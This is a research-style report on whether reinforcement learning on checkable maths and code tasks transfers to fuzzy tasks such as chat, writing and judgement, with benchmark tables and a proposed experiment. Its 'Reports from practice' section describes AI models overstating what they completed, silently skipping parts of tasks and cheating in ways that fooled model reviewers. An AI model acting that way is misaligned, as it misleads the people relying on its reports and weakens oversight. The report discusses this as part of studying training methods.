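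## Whether training on crisp tasks improves fuzzy ones

More frequent feedback helps only if somebody can eventually tell success from failure. A trainer who doesn't trust any judge of a fuzzy task can instead train the model on tasks that are easy to check and rely on *transfer*, where training on one task improves performance on another. For example, training a model on thousands of maths problems might make it better at planning a project, even though nobody rewarded it for a plan.

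### The argument for transfer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case for transfer in Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He compared reinforcement learning with the early history of pretraining. GPT-1, an OpenAI language model, learned from a narrow collection of text, which he remembers as mostly fan fiction, and did not generalize well to other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of web pages and began to do things nobody had trained it to do, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices with rough estimates.

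Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is expanding from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks. He says there is already "substantial generalization" from tasks that people can verify to tasks they can't. He has a little doubt about work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. If he is wrong, he expects models to master every verifiable task but carry only some of that skill over to the rest.

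Patel objected that someone who believed in generalisation wouldn't need to emphasise verification so much. He also asked why companies build training environments that teach models to use particular programs, such as Slack. Amodei replied that the purpose is to train on a wide range of tasks, as in pretraining, not to teach every skill separately. A commentary on the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, finds Amodei mostly right, but notes that models often do less well outside the tasks they were trained on.

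GPT-2's success doesn't show that training on verifiable tasks would improve performance on unverifiable ones. GPT-2 was trained on web pages, which include advice, essays and arguments, so it had seen examples of most kinds of writing that people later asked it for. A collection of verifiable tasks, however broad, includes no unverifiable ones. Training on it may still help if both kinds of task need the same skills.

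In response to the interview, Bowkis and colleagues argue that models' skill at writing is poor evidence of transfer from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones, because direct training on human feedback, or on a model's critiques of its own work, better explains that skill. Skill at writing therefore gives little reason to expect models to succeed at tasks that are hard to supervise.

A trainer could choose a crisp task that is closer to the fuzzy one. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, a model learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it can then design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model only learns to predict bad measurements. The trainer also needs some way to judge the new experiments to confirm that the skill carried over.

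Jacob Pfau suspects that training on crisp tasks is becoming less likely to lead to good judgement on fuzzy ones. In a comment on *Alignment is not solved*, he points out that people write explanations of their proofs as well as the proofs, which gives models many examples of how checkable work relates to clear communication. Once models go beyond what people can do, there will be fewer such examples, and human preferences will have to replace them.

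In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* (2025), Helen Toner asks where developers could grade answers automatically besides maths and code, and how far gains in those areas would carry over to others. She notes that models trained on maths and code had learned to notice mistakes, backtrack and break problems into parts, which should be useful almost anywhere. She guesses that automatic grading will cover only a small share of what people want from AI, but that transfer will let models learn most other work from hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples per field.

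Since then, developers have extended grading well beyond maths and code, using rubrics, model judges and users' reactions. This makes Toner's question about spillover harder to answer from released models. She had already run into this problem with Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for researching questions on the web. She couldn't tell whether it was good because OpenAI had found a way to grade a great deal of web research, or because training on maths and code had made web research easier to learn.

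### Training on maths and testing on chat

A controlled experiment can separate the two explanations by training a model only on crisp tasks and testing it on fuzzy ones. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, did this with several small models. They varied the prompts and the source of the reward separately, using the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts in each run. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. MATH500 is a set of maths problems. In Arena-Hard, as in AlpacaEval 2, a model judge compares responses with those of another model.

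| Training prompts and reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths, with a program checking answers | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Questions from many fields, with a model checking answers | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Maths, with a reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Questions from many fields, with a reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
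| Chat, with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Training on maths alone clearly improved the model's chat responses. On AlpacaEval 2, the improvement was 45% as large as the one from training directly on chat, and on Arena-Hard it was 71% as large. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 43% and 59%. Training on chat transferred even better to maths, raising the maths score almost as much as training on maths did.

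These figures may overstate the improvement in judgement. The starting model had learned only to continue text, so part of the gain probably came from learning to answer requests properly. Maths content alone doesn't explain the gain, because training to imitate worked maths solutions raised the AlpacaEval 2 score only to 5.2%.

A larger set of crisp tasks added little. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team had trained on about 46 times as many verifiable questions, scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2. Training directly on chat prompts was far more efficient, reaching 34.8% with 1,000 prompts and a quarter of the training steps.

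The same study partly tests Toner's guess. If maths training made other skills easier to learn, a maths-trained model should gain more from later training on chat. Yin and colleagues trained the maths-trained model on the same 5,000 chat prompts, and it scored 48.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 61.2% for the model trained on chat alone. Their Arena-Hard scores were about equal, at 80.3% and 79.4%. Training the chat-trained model on maths afterwards lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2% to 52.2%.

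The choice of judge also matters. A second model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged three of the trained versions. On AlpacaEval 2 it gave the maths-trained model 8.9% and the chat-trained model 21.9%. The order is the same as with the first judge, but Gemini didn't judge the untrained model, so the size of the gain from maths training under this judge is unknown.

### Creative writing

Creative writing is further from maths than most chat requests are. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) compared models they had trained on chat with models other teams had trained on maths. They concluded that the maths-trained models did poorly at both chat and creative writing, but some of their results for versions of Qwen2.5-7B are more mixed. WildBench, a test of chat, is scored from −100 to 100, and the other tests are scored from 0 to 100.

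| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before further training | −65.8 | 4.5 | 39.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, trained on maths | 4.9 | 35.4 | 53.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on chat, with written reasoning | 22.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Imitation of about 6,000 responses, with written reasoning | 12.0 | 33.9 | 69.5 |

In creative writing, the model trained on maths did almost as well as the one trained on chat prompts with a reward model. But a model trained to imitate 6,000 good responses did much better than either, which suggests that the original model mainly needed examples of how to respond. Different teams trained these models with different methods, so we can't tell from this comparison exactly how much the maths training contributed.

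Developers can also train models directly on creative writing. *Writing-Zero* (2025) does this with a reward model that compares two pieces of writing and gives each a score from 0 to 10.

### Why results differ between tasks and models

Training on crisp tasks can also worsen performance on other tasks. In 2025, Huan, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on maths alone (*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*). Reinforcement learning raised its average on four tests that need little reasoning from 45.7% to 53.2%. About 60% of that gain came from CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage. Training the model to imitate a stronger model's maths solutions instead lowered the average to 29.0% or 21.1%, depending on whether the solutions included long reasoning.

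Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same base model on maths problems from the same collection, and also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that could already follow instructions. Their results on the four tests were quite different:

| Test | Huan and colleagues, Qwen | Cheng and colleagues, Qwen | Cheng and colleagues, Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
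| CoQA | 10.0% → 28.2% | 11.8% → 53.6% | 52.3% → 78.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% → 70.0% | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |
| HaluEval (recognising invented facts) | 35.7% → 40.7% | 35.8% → 29.1% | 61.2% → 60.2% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% → 74.0% | 50.0% → 63.5% | 76.5% → 68.1% |

Scores on two of the four tests moved in opposite directions, despite the same starting model and similar problems. Differences in training and scoring may explain this, but one team's result on one test is still weak evidence. The tests also have definite answers, so they show whether maths training helps with other kinds of task, not whether it improves judgement.

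Other studies report limited or uneven gains. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on maths preserved other skills better than imitation did but improved them only a little. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on mathematical proofs from textbooks raised scores for reasoning with newly supplied knowledge by 4.5 percentage points but lowered scores for carrying out procedures.

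Cheng and colleagues explain such differences with a simplified model in which a policy first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Training on maths makes the strategies that solve maths problems more likely, including on other prompts that the model represents in a similar way. Let S be the strategies that training favours for a new prompt, M the strategies that work on it, and π₀ the probabilities before training. After training, the chance of choosing a strategy that works is

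π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S).

Suppose a model reviews an essay by checking its facts 50% of the time, testing its logic 30% of the time, and considering what its readers need 20% of the time. Suppose maths training then eliminates the third strategy and leaves the first two in the same proportion. The chance of choosing the right strategy rises from 30% to 37.5% (30/80) for an essay whose only serious problem is its logic, but falls from 20% to zero for one whose only serious problem is that readers won't understand it.

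Real models don't lose strategies so completely, and the proof relies on simplifying assumptions. But when the researchers compared 16 responses to each of 240 maths, science and coding questions before and after training, they found that the average number of distinct strategies per question had fallen from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the later responses used a strategy that didn't appear in the 16 earlier responses to the same question, so training also brought out some strategies that had been rare or absent.

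In one test of tool use, a user asked for five facts about axolotls, and the right response was a single call to a search tool. The original Qwen model made that call and stopped. After maths training, it made the same call, but then generated a made-up continuation of the interaction and repeated the call. Continuing to work on a problem is often useful in maths, but here it made a correct response wrong.

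### Fuzzy tasks that may not need reasoning

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike suspects that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 because the fuzzy tasks with labels don't benefit from reasoning. If he is right, those tasks are poor tests of transfer from maths, since a model could become much better at reasoning without improving on them. Reasoning might still help with fuzzy tasks that have no labels, such as planning a research project, but that would be harder to check.

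Some fuzzy tasks benefit from reasoning. Bhaskar and colleagues trained matched pairs of models, in which one model wrote out its reasoning before answering and the other did not. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reasoning raised the average on three chat benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.0. In creative writing it made little difference (83.6 without reasoning, 84.3 with it), and it lowered another Llama model's score from 84.2 to 80.9. Someone who hopes that training on maths will improve a fuzzy task can therefore first check whether longer reasoning improves the model's work on that task.

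### Reports from practice

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports a large gap between how the models he uses perform on crisp tasks and on fuzzy ones. He wrote in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) that models often exaggerate what they have done, play down problems and stop early. He sees this mostly on tasks that are large, difficult or hard to check with a program. When he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a research paper and test some further ideas, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning them. If he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically replied at once that it hadn't.

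Having another copy of the model review the work helped only partly. Reviewers sometimes accepted misleading reports, and runs in which the model cheated could look better to them than runs that achieved more. In Greenblatt's experience, models were improving faster at making work look good than at doing it well.

He suspects that the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training. A model that skips a difficult part may avoid an obvious failure and get a higher score. If he is right, the bad habits come from flawed training on fuzzy tasks, not from training on crisp ones. But his experience is evidence against strong transfer, because being good at easily checked programming tasks did not make these models reliable elsewhere.

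His evidence is mostly his own experience using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for unusually difficult work. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where even experts often disagree. Anthropic has since reported that its September 2026 models make fewer false claims of completion.

Some users have had better results with software design, which is hard to grade because a bad design may cause trouble only months later. One reports that each new OpenAI model has been better at it than the last, and believes the main difference between the models is more RLVR on more varied tasks. Others reply that developers probably also train with model judges and rubrics that cover design. Large coding projects may also reward good design indirectly, since a badly organised program is harder to extend and more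 likely to fail its tests later.

METR found that many code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software, would not be good enough to merge into the project. Reviewers also consider whether other programmers can understand and maintain the code.

Comparing several generations of models would reveal more about transfer. Suppose an older model passes the tests on 40 of 100 problems and reviewers accept 20 of those 40 changes, while a newer model passes 80 and reviewers accept 40. The newer model passes twice as often, but reviewers still reject half of the changes that pass. If they accepted 60, the quality that tests don't measure would probably have improved too. That improvement might still come from training the newer model directly on reviewers' preferences instead of from transfer.

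### Progress on both kinds of task

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The Xena Project reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

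Progress on fuzzier work has also been fast. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often reviewers judge an agent's work to be at least as good as a human professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

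These results show that AI has improved on fuzzy tasks too, but they don't show that training on crisp tasks caused the improvement. Developers also train directly on fuzzy tasks. DeepSeek used preference reward models alongside verifiers, and OpenAI and Cursor have both trained on users' reactions. Newer models may also have better pretraining, better tools and more time to work on each project. The mathematics results don't isolate the effect of crisp training either, because OpenAI's model may have learned to choose promising approaches partly from fuzzier feedback.

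A freelance project also includes crisp parts, and improving those can raise the success rate even if the agent's judgement stays the same. Suppose a project has five parts that a program could check and one that needs judgement. If an agent gets each part right 60% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole project 0.6⁶ = 4.7% of the time. If training raises its success on each checkable part to 95% and leaves the other part at 60%, it completes 0.95⁵ × 0.6 = 46% of projects. That would be very useful to clients, but it wouldn't be transfer from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones.

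### How to isolate transfer

Yin and colleagues' design could be extended to answer the question more directly. The experiment should start with a model that already answers ordinary requests well, so that learning how to respond doesn't count as transfer. The researchers would make several copies of it and treat them differently:

| Copy | Further training | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | None | Gives the starting score |
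| B | Maths and code, with rewards only from programs | Measures transfer |
| C | The same prompts as B, with random rewards | Shows whether B's gains depend on correct rewards |
| D | The fuzzy task itself, with the best available judge | Shows what direct training achieves |

B, C and D would get the same amount of compute. No human preferences, model judges or rubrics could influence B's training or the choice of which version of B to keep. The researchers would repeat each run with several random seeds and at least two model families, because Qwen and Gemma responded so differently to training on maths.

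Blinded experts would then compare the copies' work on new fuzzy tasks, with separate scores for the parts a program could check. If the experts preferred B's work to A's 55% of the time, reliably detecting that preference would take about 780 independent comparisons. If D also improved, the researchers could calculate the share of D's gain that B achieved without direct training, (B − A) / (D − A), which has the same form as PGR. Testing B at several points during training would show whether this share keeps growing or levels off, as the General-Reasoner result suggests it might.

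For hard-to-supervise tasks, the researchers would need hidden answers, such as the results of studies that finished after the model's training data ended. They could also ask each copy to report on an experiment with known flaws and count how many of those flaws appear in the report. B might even do better than D on such tasks, because D's judge could have rewarded convincing mistakes and B's training would not have.

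Outside researchers could run this experiment on small open models, but only a large developer could run it on the most capable ones, because the experiment requires a version of the model from before most of its training on fuzzy tasks.
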